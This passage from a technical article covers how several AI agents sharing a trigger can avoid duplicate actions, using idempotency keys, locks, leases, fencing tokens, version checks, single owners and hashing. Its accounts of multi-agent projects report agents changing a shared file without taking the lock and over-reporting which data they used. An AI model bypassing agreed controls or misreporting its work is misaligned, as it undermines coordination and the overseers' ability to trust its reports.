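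Li also measured how much keys help in practice. In the simulated services, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat originally accepted a key. Li then changed the services so that all of them did, and ran the same faults again with four models:

| Share of episodes with a duplicate | Original services | Keys accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All tested faults | 28% | 4% |
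| Request delayed and still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, even though no extra software forced them to. When requests were delayed, nearly all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their original attempt without a key. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced a duplicate. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

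Waiting worked less well when the delay was unpredictable. With delays of up to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking and retrying achieved exactly one execution in 84% of episodes and took an average of 50 simulated minutes per episode. Software that attached keys achieved exactly one execution in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

Keys prevent duplicates only if the receiving service discards repeated requests. In *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from failures, keys sent by the agent's software at first improved results over plain retries by only 12 percentage points, because some services didn't discard repeats. Once all 12 workflows did, 960 runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 produced no duplicates. A few runs still failed for other reasons, mostly because the model's provider rejected the request before the agent had called any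 tool.

These experiments all concern agents that repeat their own requests. They show that receivers can reliably discard repeats and that models will use keys, but not that two agents will choose the same key. With random keys, two watchers would duplicate orders as often as with no keys. No one seems to have tested shared keys based on the trigger.

If the agents do share a key, having several of them becomes an advantage, because the purchasing agent can safely take over the order if the warehouse agent crashes partway through. The agents still duplicate their reasoning, but they could avoid most of this by claiming the shortage under the same key before starting.

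Many suppliers don't accept keys. Li thinks the share of real services that do may be even lower than two in eleven. When a supplier doesn't accept them, the manufacturer can keep a table of keys in its own database and have its software insert the key there before contacting the supplier. This stops two agents from both ordering, but after a crash the software still can't tell whether the order went out. Including the key in the order as a customer reference helps, much as Stripe advises developers to attach their own identifier to whatever they create. The supplier's system won't reject a second order with the same reference, but a clerk might notice the duplicate, and the manufacturer's agents can search for the reference before ordering again.

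## Locks, leases and checks at the moment of acting

If the supplier doesn't recognise keys, the manufacturer has to make sure by itself that only one agent orders. The agents could try leaving notes in a shared file. Each agent reads the file, and if nobody has written "I'm ordering P", it writes that and places the order. This fails in the same way as reading the ledger and then ordering:

| Time | Warehouse agent | Purchasing agent |
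|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Reads the file and finds no note | |
| 10:00:08 | | Reads the file and finds no note |
| 10:00:11 | Writes its note | |
| 10:00:14 | | Writes its note |
| 10:00:50 | Orders 100 | |
| 10:00:53 | | Orders 100 |

The notes help a little by shortening the gap from 45 seconds to six. If the purchasing agent checks every half hour, the chance of a duplicate falls from 2.5% to about 0.3%. But if one notification starts both agents at the same moment, both will probably still find an empty file.

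Writing the note before reading the file doesn't solve the problem either. If both agents write before either reads, each finds the other's note, and if both withdraw, nobody orders. Giving the warehouse agent priority also fails. The purchasing agent may write its note, find no other and order. The warehouse agent then writes its note, finds the purchasing agent's, relies on its priority and orders too.

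A claim works because checking for an earlier claim and recording a new one happen in a single atomic step. *Parallel subagents*, course slides from UT Austin, shows how to do this without a database. On one machine, an agent can create a directory named after the task. The operating system lets only one agent create it, and the others get an error.

Agents with separate copies of a project can use git, a version-control system, to claim tasks. An agent adds a file named after the task and containing the agent's name, then pushes (uploads) it to the shared copy. Git rejects a push that doesn't build on the latest shared version, so the slower agent has to merge the other agent's file with its own. It finds that their contents conflict and picks another task. If both files contained only "taken", git would merge them without reporting a conflict, and both agents could start work.

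As with idempotency keys, either method works only if all the agents use the same name for the task, so software should build the name from the occurrence.

### Why reads and writes are not enough

Herlihy proved in *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991) that ordinary reads and writes can't replace the atomic step if no agent should ever have to wait for another. The proof concerns consensus, a problem in which each agent proposes a value, such as its own name, and all must agree on one of the proposed values. Each agent must finish in a finite number of steps, even if the others are slow or have crashed.

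The consensus number of an operation is the largest number of agents that can always reach consensus with it, using ordinary reads and writes as well:

| Operation | Consensus number |
|---|---|
| Read or write one value | 1 |
| Test-and-set: set a flag and learn whether it was already set | 2 |
| Write n values in one step | 2n − 2 |
| Compare-and-swap: replace a value only if it is still the expected one | Unlimited |

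To see why reads and writes have the number 1, suppose that two agents had a method that used nothing else. At some point the result would still be open, but the next step by either agent would settle it. If the warehouse agent moved next, the result would be "warehouse", and if the purchasing agent moved next, it would be "purchasing". There are three possibilities:

- If one agent's next step is a read, it changes nothing that the other can see. The other agent, continuing alone, would reach the same result with or without that read.
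- If the agents write to different places, the outcome is the same in either order.
- If they write to the same place, the later write erases the earlier one. The agent that wrote last can't tell whether the other wrote at all.

In each case, a step that should have settled the result makes no difference that an agent could detect. The method therefore can't exist.

Test-and-set, which works like creating a directory, has consensus number 2 because a losing agent can tell only that it lost. That is enough to identify the winner when there are two agents, but not when there are more. Test-and-set still prevents a double order, since exactly one agent wins however many try. But an agent that may later have to take over must be able to identify the winner. Inserting a database record that contains the winner's name solves this, because every losing agent can read the record.

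Agents that use random choices can reach consensus with reads and writes alone, although nobody can say in advance how many steps they will need. Agents can also manage without an atomic step if they are willing to wait. Leslie Lamport's bakery algorithm, published in 1974, works like the numbered tickets in a shop. Each agent has its own line in the shared file, which only that agent changes:

1. The agent marks its line "choosing", reads the other lines, writes down a number one higher than the highest it found, and removes the mark.
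2. It waits until no other agent is choosing.
3. It waits until no other agent has a lower number. If two have the same number, the one whose name comes first in the alphabet goes first.
4. It does its work and sets its number back to zero.

Without the "choosing" mark, the purchasing and warehouse agents could both see an empty file and pick the number 1. If the purchasing agent were slow to write its number, the warehouse agent would see no competitor and start. The purchasing agent would then write its 1, win the alphabetical tie-break, and start as well.

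The algorithm doesn't contradict Herlihy's result, because the agents wait for one another. If an agent crashes during its turn, the agents behind it wait indefinitely. Lamport assumed that a failed process's number would eventually return to zero, but a line in a shared file stays until somebody changes it. Every agent would also have to follow all four steps exactly, so a manufacturer whose database offers atomic inserts has little reason to use the algorithm.

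### From locks to leases

A lock gives one agent the exclusive right to act until it releases the lock. This makes agents take turns, but that alone doesn't prevent duplicates. If the purchasing agent reads "no open order" in the ledger, waits for the lock and then orders, it may duplicate an order placed while it was waiting. It has to read the ledger after getting the lock and hold the lock until its own order is visible there.

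In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a lock covers too little. Four agents worked on the same shop orders at the same time, some cancelling an order while others changed its address. Without any control, they broke the rules of the task an average of 4.97 times per run. Locking each tool call separately reduced this only to 4.91, because the lock was free while an agent was planning. One lock around each agent's whole sequence of reading, planning and writing removed the violations but made agents wait.

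A lease is a lock that expires after a fixed time, so a holder that crashes doesn't block the others for good. Gray and Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of shared files. But a lease can expire while its holder is still working. Suppose that agent A takes a 60-second lease and needs 90 seconds to place its order:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A takes the lease, reads "stock 8, no open order" and starts preparing an order |
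| 60 | A's lease expires |
| 61 | B takes the lease and reads "stock 8, no open order" |
| 80 | B orders 100 |
| 90 | A, unaware that its lease has expired, orders 100 |

Checking its lease just before ordering would make A less likely to order after the lease expires, but it can't rule this out. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains that a program can pause between the check and the write, or the network can delay the request after it is sent. GitHub once had network delays of about 90 seconds, and the database HBase used to have this fault because programs sometimes paused for minutes to free memory. Even without such a pause or delay, an agent can outlast its lease if its reasoning takes too long.

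A longer lease makes an overlap less likely but delays recovery. A 45-minute lease would cover nearly all the Claude Code turns that Anthropic measured, but if the holder crashed just after taking it, no agent would order for 45 minutes. Software can instead keep renewing a short lease while the agent's program is running. Another agent can then take over quickly after a crash, but the software may also keep renewing the lease of an agent that is stuck. If the holder loses its network connection, its renewals fail and another agent takes over while the holder is still working.

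#### What a fencing token stops

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time the lock service grants the lease. Suppose A gets 33 and B gets 34, and each sends its token with its order. The supplier's system records the highest token it has received. If A's order arrives after B's, the system rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

The token doesn't help if A finishes late but still ahead of B. If A needs 75 seconds, its lease has expired by the time it orders, but the supplier has not yet seen the number 34. B read the ledger at 61 seconds, before A's order existed, so it orders at 80 seconds with a valid token. The numbers arrive in the right sequence and the supplier accepts both orders:

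| Protection | B orders at 80 seconds, A at 90 | A orders at 75 seconds, B at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Lease only | 200 parts | 200 parts |
| Lease and fencing token | 100 parts | 200 parts |
| Lease and a key for the occurrence | 100 parts | 100 parts |

A fencing token stops an outdated holder from acting after its successor has acted. It doesn't limit how many holders may act, so the manufacturer also needs a key for the occurrence. The key alone would be enough for a single order, but the token matters when a response involves several changes to the same record. For example, if A and B were both revising a delivery schedule, a late change from A could undo B's work even if each change had its own key.

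B could also prevent the duplicate by sending its token to the supplier as soon as it takes over, before it reads the orders. B would then find A's order if it arrived before the token, and the supplier would refuse the order if it arrived after. This requires a supplier that stores tokens and shows new orders immediately, and few are likely to do both.

### The argument over Redlock

Kleppmann wrote about fencing tokens in a critique of Redlock, a method for creating leases with the data store Redis. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, had designed Redlock to be safer than relying on a single server. A program requests the same lease from several independent Redis servers, typically five, and holds it if a majority grant it and enough time remains before it expires. Sanfilippo replied to Kleppmann a day later, writing as antirez (2016).

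Kleppmann's advice depends on what happens if the lock fails. If two programs would only repeat some computing or send the same notification twice, the lock is for efficiency, and a single Redis server is good enough. If they could corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose, the lock is for correctness. Kleppmann considered Redlock too complicated for efficiency, and not safe enough for correctness because it produces no rising number to use as a fencing token and relies on assumptions about time.

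In Kleppmann's example of the problem with time, one client gets the lease from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lease expires early there and the server grants it to another client, which also gets it from servers 4 and 5. Both clients now have a majority. antirez answered that administrators can prevent such jumps and that Redlock only needs computers to measure durations at roughly the same rate, for instance by measuring five seconds to within 10%. But he agreed that Redis should switch to a kind of clock that cannot jump.

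Kleppmann also described a client that pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and wakes after the lease has expired. Antirez had the better argument here, because a Redlock client checks the time again after collecting the replies and discards the lease if too much time has passed. The client can still pause after this check, but antirez pointed out that every lock that expires has this problem.

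They disagreed most about fencing tokens. antirez argued that people need locks most when they have no other control over the resource, as when a program calls an outside service or moves a physical object. If the resource can refuse outdated writes, a strong lock may be unnecessary. Where a check is possible, he preferred a random token. Each new lock holder writes its token to the record when it starts, and later changes the record only if that token is still there. This would also catch an agent that finishes late but before its successor, if the successor has already written its token.

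*The Redlock Algorithm*, a later summary on a website under Sanfilippo's pen name, antirez, reports that both men accept fencing as the stronger protection where the resource supports it. It recommends fencing or a consensus-based system where a failed lock would be catastrophic. Sanfilippo was more sceptical in his original reply, where he called fencing tokens unrealistic as a general solution.

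Much of the dispute matters little to the manufacturer, because its agents can still be working when a lease expires, even if every clock is right. Its supplier also doesn't support tokens, like the outside services antirez had in mind. So the lease can make duplicates rare but can't rule them out, which by Kleppmann's test is enough for spare parts but not for medicine.

### What happened when agents used locks

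*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how 16 Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler that could build the Linux operating system. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. No agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder through git, as in the UT Austin example, and removed the file when it had finished.

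This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Claims help agents divide separate tasks among themselves, but compiling the kernel was effectively one task. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler compile a randomly chosen majority of the kernel's files, so each agent tested the new compiler on different files and found different bugs.

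Two of Carlini's other observations show why leases should not depend on the agents. One agent accidentally killed the program running it. Lock files don't expire, so any task claimed by such an agent stays claimed. Carlini also found that Claude couldn't tell how much time had passed and would run tests for hours unless something stopped it. An agent like that won't notice when a 60-second lease runs out, so ordinary software has to track the time.

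Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which sessions work as teammates and claim tasks from a shared list. The software locks a file while it records a claim, so two teammates can't claim the same task. They also can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are marked complete. But teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task, which blocks the tasks that depend on it until somebody corrects the status. Claims cover tasks, not files, so Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work.

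Cursor had less success when it left the locking to the agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank that used a shared file to claim tasks and see what the others were doing. A lock protected the file, but the agents held it too long or forgot to release it. Some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting.

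Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help and that the agents rarely used a tool for waiting on one another's work. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but not the confusion, and the agents still preferred small, safe changes to difficult tasks. Cursor eventually gave planning and execution to separate agents.

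Lin also reports a case much like several agents sharing a trigger. When Cursor required every change to leave the whole program working, one small error could lead many agents to try to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Cursor then accepted a small, steady number of errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon. That works for a program that someone will check before release, but the manufacturer can't tolerate duplicate orders in the same way.

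These accounts come from the companies that sell the agents and describe models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may handle locks better. Cursor's agents had to remember to release a lock that all 20 needed, while Claude Code's software holds its lock only long enough to record a claim. An agent that fails to get a claim can move on to other work instead of waiting. The manufacturer would do better with Claude Code's design, plus a time limit on each claim in case the agent holding it crashes.

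### Checking at the end instead

Cursor's second approach is optimistic concurrency control. An agent notes the version number of everything it reads instead of taking a lock. When the agent tries to save its result, the database checks that those versions are still current and, if they are, saves the result in the same atomic step. Otherwise, the database rejects the result and the agent starts again.

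Since the database makes the check at the moment of writing, a long gap no longer causes a wrong result. It causes wasted work instead. Suppose that the relevant records change at random c times a minute on average, and that each attempt takes L minutes. The chance that nothing changes during an attempt is e^(−cL), so an agent that starts afresh after each failure needs e^(cL) attempts on average. If the records change once a minute:

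| Length of an attempt | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 1.001 |
| 45 seconds | 2.1 |
| 5 minutes | 148 |

Many of these failures would be unnecessary. If the stock of P drops from 8 to 7 while the agent is preparing its order, the version number changes but the order is still right. The database could instead check the instruction's condition when it records the order, accepting it only if the stock is below 10 and no order for P is open. The database must also allow only one open order for each part, because otherwise two agents could add separate records at the same moment, as with the two doctors. The order must not go to the supplier until the database has accepted the record, since rejecting the record doesn't cancel an order already sent.

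#### Finding out what an agent has read

A version check requires a list of what the agent has read, which language models don't reliably provide. *S-Bus* builds the list by logging every request an agent makes for shared data. In one of its examples, several agents work on the same software bug. Two agents read a description of the database, and another then changes the description to a different type of database. When the two agents try to save their work, S-Bus rejects it because the description has changed, so they read the new version and correct their work.

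In tests where many agents wrote to the same data, S-Bus and two established databases received a combined 472,750 attempted writes. They let no agent overwrite changes it hadn't seen, but they rejected 427,308 of the attempts, about nine in ten, and each rejection may waste minutes of a real agent's reasoning.

The log also misses some of the data that agents use. In one experiment, only 26% of the shared data that a step drew on was requested in that step, because an agent can reuse text already in its context. Keeping the log for the whole session raised this to 99.8% of the data that agents reported using. But the agents over-reported. A model acting as judge found that 32% of the reported uses were wrong, and a human judge found that 49% were.

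The check also does not ensure that the agents' contributions fit together. When several agents wrote one shared text, 100% of the results contradicted themselves with S-Bus and 86% without it. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including those that disagreed, whereas without it later writers erased much of the earlier work. *S-Bus* therefore recommends the method only where each agent writes to its own part and reads the others'.

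### Telling the agent what has changed

Locks make agents wait, and version checks make them start again. *CoAgent* (June 2026) describes software that instead notifies an agent when a change affects something the agent has read. The agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its plan. A conventional program can't do this because it has no information about why it read a value.

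The software ranks the agents before they start, and the result should match what they would have produced by working one after another in that order. It then applies three rules:

- **Reading.** An agent sees the changes made by agents ranked ahead of it, but not those made by agents ranked behind it.
- **Writing.** Changes take effect immediately. If an agent makes a change that should have come before another agent's, the software undoes the later-ranked change where necessary and puts both in the right order. Each tool therefore has to come with a way to reverse its effect.
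- **Notification.** If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the lower-ranked agent gets a notice before its next step. Notices never go the other way, which prevents the endless corrections in the halving example.

*CoAgent* tested this on ten tasks, five from a simulated office and five from the repair of a live computing cluster. It paired each task with a second one written to conflict with it, and had two agents do the pair at the same time. Each pair ran ten times with each method. A trial counted as correct if its result matched that of doing the tasks one after the other, in either order.

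| Method | Speed compared with one after the other | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks at the end | 0.93 times | 0.95 rejected attempts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Within 5% of the correctness of working one after the other |

Locks and version checks both made correct results much more common but removed nearly all the benefit of having agents work at the same time. With locks, agents deadlocked because they began by reading widely. Several agents could hold a read lock on the same data, but none could change it until all the others released their locks. When two agents each tried to change something the other had read, neither could continue, and the software had to undo one agent's work and restart it.

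Version checks used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as having the agents work one after the other, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many.

One of the ten pairs was the case in which one agent repaired faulty services while another made a test copy of one of them. *CoAgent* gives the times for a single run with each method:

| Method | Time | Did the copy have the correct version? |
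|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Version checks at the end | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

With version checks, the copying agent lost about 32 seconds of work and had to start again. With CoAgent, it received a notice as soon as the other agent repaired the original service. It reread the service, saw that only the version of its copy was wrong, and changed that setting. The whole repair took 6.4 seconds.

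The method relies on agents to judge whether a notice matters, and in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged one it had received. The test used DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model, and stronger models may make fewer mistakes. But the test covered only ten pairs designed to conflict, with two agents each, so it doesn't show how CoAgent would perform on ordinary work or with larger teams.

CoAgent also requires every action to go through a tool that declares what it reads and changes. Many agents work through a general command line, which declares neither, so CoAgent uses another agent to build suitable tools as they are needed. Over 71 cluster-repair tasks, this agent built 25 tools. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with only a command line. The improvement seems to have come from the tools' guidance on what to check, not from better coordination.

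### Actions that nobody can take back

CoAgent corrects mistakes through a form of compensation, which means taking another action to reverse the effect of an earlier one. Database researchers proposed a similar approach, called a saga, in 1987 for long transactions with several steps. If a step fails, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order. For example, a holiday-booking agent could cancel its hotel and flight if it couldn't get a rental car.

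Some actions, such as payments and emails to outsiders, can't be reliably undone. CoAgent holds such an action until every higher-ranked agent has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. If the supplier didn't accept cancellations, the purchasing agent would have to wait for the warehouse agent to finish, and would then find the open order and stop. This prevents the duplicate order but removes the benefit of working at the same time. For an instruction whose only action is a purchase, an ordinary claim is a simpler way to prevent duplicates.

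Atomix similarly has the developer label each tool by whether the software can delay its effect, reverse it afterwards, or do neither. It carries out reversible actions immediately, but holds emails and payments until the agent's work is complete and no earlier work on the same data can still arrive. Meanwhile, the agent receives a message that its email is queued.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 runs in which a problem such as a failed tool, an outdated reading or a timeout meant that an email should not have gone out.

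| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Returning to an earlier saved state | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |

All the methods delivered every email in another 500 runs where sending it was correct. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. The wrong-label result shows how much depends on the developer. Atomix also relies on developers to declare which data each tool affects. When they declared too little, agents broke the task's rules 66 times in 200 trials.

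Simpler methods did nearly as well as Atomix when Mohammadi and colleagues combined several kinds of fault. At the lower of two fault rates, Atomix completed 84% of runs without an error, compared with 82% for version checks and 81% for one lock around each agent's work. These differences could be due to chance. Atomix's advantage was that agents neither waited nor had their work rejected. The waits in that test averaged only about a tenth of a second because the agents' planning was mostly simulated. Both the waits and the time lost to rejected work would be much longer for agents that spend minutes thinking.

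Atomix cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has to order part P and email a customer a delivery date. Atomix can hold both actions until the plan is final, but it must then carry out one before the other, and the second may fail. If it does, Atomix can only retry it and then report which action succeeded. The agent should place the order first and send the email only after the supplier confirms the order, because a missing email is easier to fix than a delivery date promised for a part that was never ordered.

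## Giving each trigger a single owner

Locks, keys and version checks let several agents try to order part P but allow only one to succeed. The principal can also decide in advance which agent may order it. All three agents still watch the stock, but the assistant and the warehouse agent only report a shortage. The purchasing agent is the trigger's owner, the only agent that acts on it, no matter which one notices it. It reads the reports, decides whether P needs an order and, if so, places it.

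Viktor's *How to Stop Two AI Tools From Doing the Same Work Twice* makes the same distinction between reading and writing. Viktor sells an AI agent for Slack, so the advice is partly marketing, but the reasoning is sound. Ten tools reading the same data will at worst produce an outdated dashboard, but two tools that can both email customers may email the same customer twice. Viktor's rule is to remove a shared trigger from one of the two systems.

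| Failure | With the purchasing agent as owner |
|---|---|
| Two agents read "no open order" and both order | Gone, if the others cannot order |
| One agent orders P while another has the machines adjusted to a different part | Gone, because one agent chooses the response |
| Each agent leaves the order to another | Less likely, because the job belongs to one of them |
| The purchasing agent has crashed | Remains, and nobody fills in |
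| The purchasing agent relies on an old reading of the ledger | Remains |
| The purchasing agent wrongly decides that P needs no order | Remains, and nobody else orders |

A single owner prevents duplicates only if it handles one report at a time. Many products start a new session for every event, so if the warehouse agent and the assistant both report the shortage, two sessions of the purchasing agent may start, and both may order. This is how Bob's three sessions came to fix the same bug, although they all belonged to one agent. The manufacturer should put the reports in a queue that a single session works through, or have each session claim the shortage before it starts work.

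When the owner receives a report, it should check the stock and the open orders itself before ordering. A long delay between that check and the order now does less harm because no other agent can place an order in the meantime, although a manager could still do so by phoning the supplier.

An owner also sets the threshold for a vague condition. With only a claim, 34% of the advice that GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 judged would have led to a response, because at least one of them flagged it. If Kimi-K2 had owned the decision, only the 20% it flagged would have.

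The drawback is that extra watchers can't make up for the owner's mistakes. Suppose that each of three watchers independently misses one shortage in ten, and the owner wrongly dismisses one reported shortage in twenty. All three watchers miss only 0.1% of shortages, but the manufacturer still fails to order in about 5.1% of cases. Improving the owner's accuracy would reduce that figure far more than adding watchers.

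### Choosing the owner

The simplest way is for the principal to name the owner in the instruction. This needs no communication between the agents, but the principal has to know which agents have the trigger. Viktor recommends a table of what each AI tool can change, what job it does and who is responsible for it, and expects most companies to find a job with two owners. In node-cron, a scheduling tool for programs that run in several copies, an administrator names the owner by setting a variable to "true" on one copy and "false" on the others. If the variable is missing, the program stops with an error at startup. Only the copy marked "true" runs the job, so the job doesn't run if that copy fails.

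The instruction has to give the owner the decision ("purchasing decides"), not just describe the owner as the expert ("purchasing knows most about suppliers"). Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams of agents did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew who the expert was. The teams tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

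A dispatcher works well when any of several agents could do the job. It is an ordinary program that receives every report and assigns each shortage to one free agent. But it must detect when two reports concern the same shortage, or it will give the job to two agents. Many job queues also send a job out again if the worker doesn't confirm in time that it has finished, so a second agent may receive the job while a slow one is still working on it.

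The agents' software can also elect a leader by voting. Elastic's *Leader Election, Why Should I Care?* describes the default method in the search system Elasticsearch, where each computer votes for the one with the lowest identification number it knows of. Election methods usually require a majority. With three agents, a candidate needs two votes, so an agent that has lost contact with the other two can't elect itself. The majority requirement prevents the double notices that Alertmanager sends when the network splits, but if no two agents can communicate, no agent acts. With only two agents, the election fails if either is down.

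### When agents have different lists

A hash can pick an owner without votes or other messages between the agents. Each agent computes a number from the name of the occurrence, such as a shortage, divides it by the number of agents and uses the remainder to pick an agent from a list. This spreads different occurrences across the agents. The method works only if all the agents have the same list and use the same name for the occurrence.

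Suppose the full list is assistant (0), purchasing (1) and warehouse (2), and the hash of "reorder-P:311" is 17. Dividing 17 by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the warehouse agent should order. But the purchasing agent has had no reply from the warehouse agent for a minute and has removed it from its own list. It therefore divides 17 by 2, gets a remainder of 1, and places the order itself. The warehouse agent was only slow, so it orders too, and 200 parts arrive.

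Other hash values give other results, which depend on the remainder after dividing by 6:

| Remainder | Owner on the full list (assistant and warehouse agents) | Owner on the short list (purchasing agent) | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assistant | Assistant | 1 |
| 1 | Purchasing | Purchasing | 1 |
| 2 | Warehouse | Assistant | 1 |
| 3 | Assistant | Purchasing | 2 |
| 4 | Purchasing | Assistant | 0 |
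| 5 | Warehouse | Purchasing | 2 |

While the lists differ, a third of shortages lead to two orders and a sixth lead to none. When the remainder is 4, the purchasing agent and the assistant each leave the order to the other.

Rendezvous hashing reduces the problem. Each agent computes a separate score for every agent on its list from that agent's name and the name of the shortage, and the agent with the highest score owns the shortage. Removing the warehouse agent then changes the owner only of shortages that the warehouse agent would have owned. In the same situation, one shortage in six leads to two orders and none goes unanswered. But if the warehouse agent has crashed and is still on the assistant's list, one shortage in six gets no order, because the purchasing agent leaves it to the assistant and the assistant leaves it to the warehouse agent. A claim would prevent the duplicate orders,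 but only a deputy would help with the missing ones.

### Writing the owner into the instruction

The original instruction is short:

> If stock of part P falls below 10 and no order is open, order 100.

A version with an owner and a deputy could read:

> All agents: if stock of part P is below 10 and no order is open, add a row to the shortage table, unless it is already there. Name the row "reorder-P:" plus the number of the latest order for P. Purchasing agent: you own these rows. Claim each new row, then check the stock and the open orders again. If P needs an order, order 100, give the row's name as our reference, and write the order number in the row. If it doesn't, write "no order", the reason, and a date on which the row reopens. Warehouse agent: you are the deputy. If nobody has claimed a row one hour after it appeared, claim it and follow the same steps. If a row still has no result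 one hour after purchasing claimed it, ask the production manager instead of ordering. All agents: never order P without first claiming the row. If your claim fails, stop.

The claim prevents both agents from acting on the same trigger during the handover. If the purchasing agent wakes up after 61 minutes, its claim fails because the warehouse agent has already claimed the row.

An hour's wait is longer than nearly all the Claude Code turns that Anthropic measured, and the delay matters little for a part that takes weeks to arrive. For an alert about a failing server, a minute or two would make more sense, although the deputy would then sometimes step in unnecessarily. Ordinary software should time the wait and start the deputy, because agents lose track of time.

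The owner also has to record a decision *not* to order. Otherwise the deputy can't tell whether the owner has decided P is no longer needed or has crashed, and it will order the part. The entry needs a reopening date because the row keeps the same name until the next order. Without one, if the purchasing agent wrote "no order" because someone had just returned 22 units, the row would still be closed at the next real shortage.

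If the owner claims a row and then stops responding, it may or may not have placed the order. The production manager can search the supplier's orders for the reference, and the delay from asking does little harm if the part isn't urgent.

A deputy can also take over too readily. *Tale of leader election, failure detection and false positives* (2022) describes how Amazon's DynamoDB database reduced this problem. A copy of the data that loses contact with its leader first checks with the other copies, and doesn't start an election if they report a healthy leader. This greatly reduced needless elections. Before updating a machine's software, DynamoDB also marks the machine as ineligible to lead, so another takes over without waiting for a failure. The manufacturer could do the same by naming the deputy as owner before switching the purchasing agent to a new model.

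### What scheduled jobs show

Engineers have long experience with a simpler trigger, the time of day. Cron, a standard program, starts jobs at set times. If it runs on a single machine, no jobs start while that machine is down, but if several machines run it independently, every job starts several times.

Davidovič, in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, explains how Google solved this for its data centres. Google runs several copies of its cron service, normally three, and one of them is the leader. Only the leader starts jobs:

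1. At the scheduled time, the leader announces that it is about to start a particular job, and waits until a majority of the copies have recorded this.
2. It asks the data centre's scheduling system to run the job.
3. It announces that the launch is finished, and a majority record that too.

If the leader fails, the others notice within seconds and choose a new one, usually in well under a minute. The new leader may then find a launch with a recorded start but no recorded end. To resolve this, Davidovič requires either that repeating the launch is harmless or that the new leader can look up whether it happened. One solution is to name each job before launching it, so that the new leader can look for that name and start only the jobs that are missing.

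The name has to include the scheduled time. If a job runs every few minutes and the leader fails just after starting it, the job may finish before the new leader takes over. Without the time in the name, the new leader can't match the finished job to a particular launch, and starts it again. The order number in "reorder-P:311" prevents the same confusion between two shortages.

Where Google can't avoid both errors, it prefers skipping a launch to doubling one, because a job's owner can run a skipped job later but nobody can take back a newsletter that went out twice. Davidovič calls this "fail closed". Alertmanager is designed to do the opposite and risk sending an alert twice rather than miss it. Failing closed doesn't suit every job, since a company can skip one of many clean-up runs but not the monthly payroll. It also works only if someone is watching for skipped jobs. At the manufacturer,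 a simple program could send the production manager a daily list of shortages that have gone a day without a result.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs on many machines, gives a weaker guarantee. Kubernetes' *CronJob* states that a schedule creates a job "approximately once" each time, and may sometimes create two jobs or none, so developers should make their jobs idempotent. They can forbid a new run while the previous one is still going, but only within one schedule, so two schedules that do the same work can still run at the same time.

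The safeguards can cause a missed run. Suppose a job is due every minute and the scheduling program is down from 8:29 to 10:21. By default, Kubernetes finds more than 100 missed starts, logs an error and doesn't start the job. If the developer has set a 200-second deadline for late starts, Kubernetes counts only the three starts missed in the last 200 seconds and runs the job at 10:22. A principal could set a similar deadline for agents, so that an owner returning from a long outage doesn't act on reports that no longer matter.

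Kubernetes also offers developers code for electing a leader, but its *leaderelection* documentation (2024) warns that the code "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". By default, a leader gives up leadership after 10 seconds without renewing its lease, and another can take over after 15, which leaves a reasonable margin for a program that stops at once. But an agent that needs 45 seconds to place an order could send it half a minute after its successor took over, unless software blocks its ordering tool as soon as it loses the lease. Even experienced operators get this wrong. In *Leader Election*, a conference talk about fencing and alternatives to leader election, Medworth (2025) cited a serious outage at a Google service whose engineers had thought they were doing everything right.

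### One agent for everyone, or one each

Scheduled jobs don't show whether language models work better with an owner. The most direct evidence comes from Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, who compared a single agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had an agent of their own. They tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios, in four simulated settings where people share something scarce:

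- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers want their fixes in a release, but there isn't time to test them all.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so someone else's routine appointment has to move.
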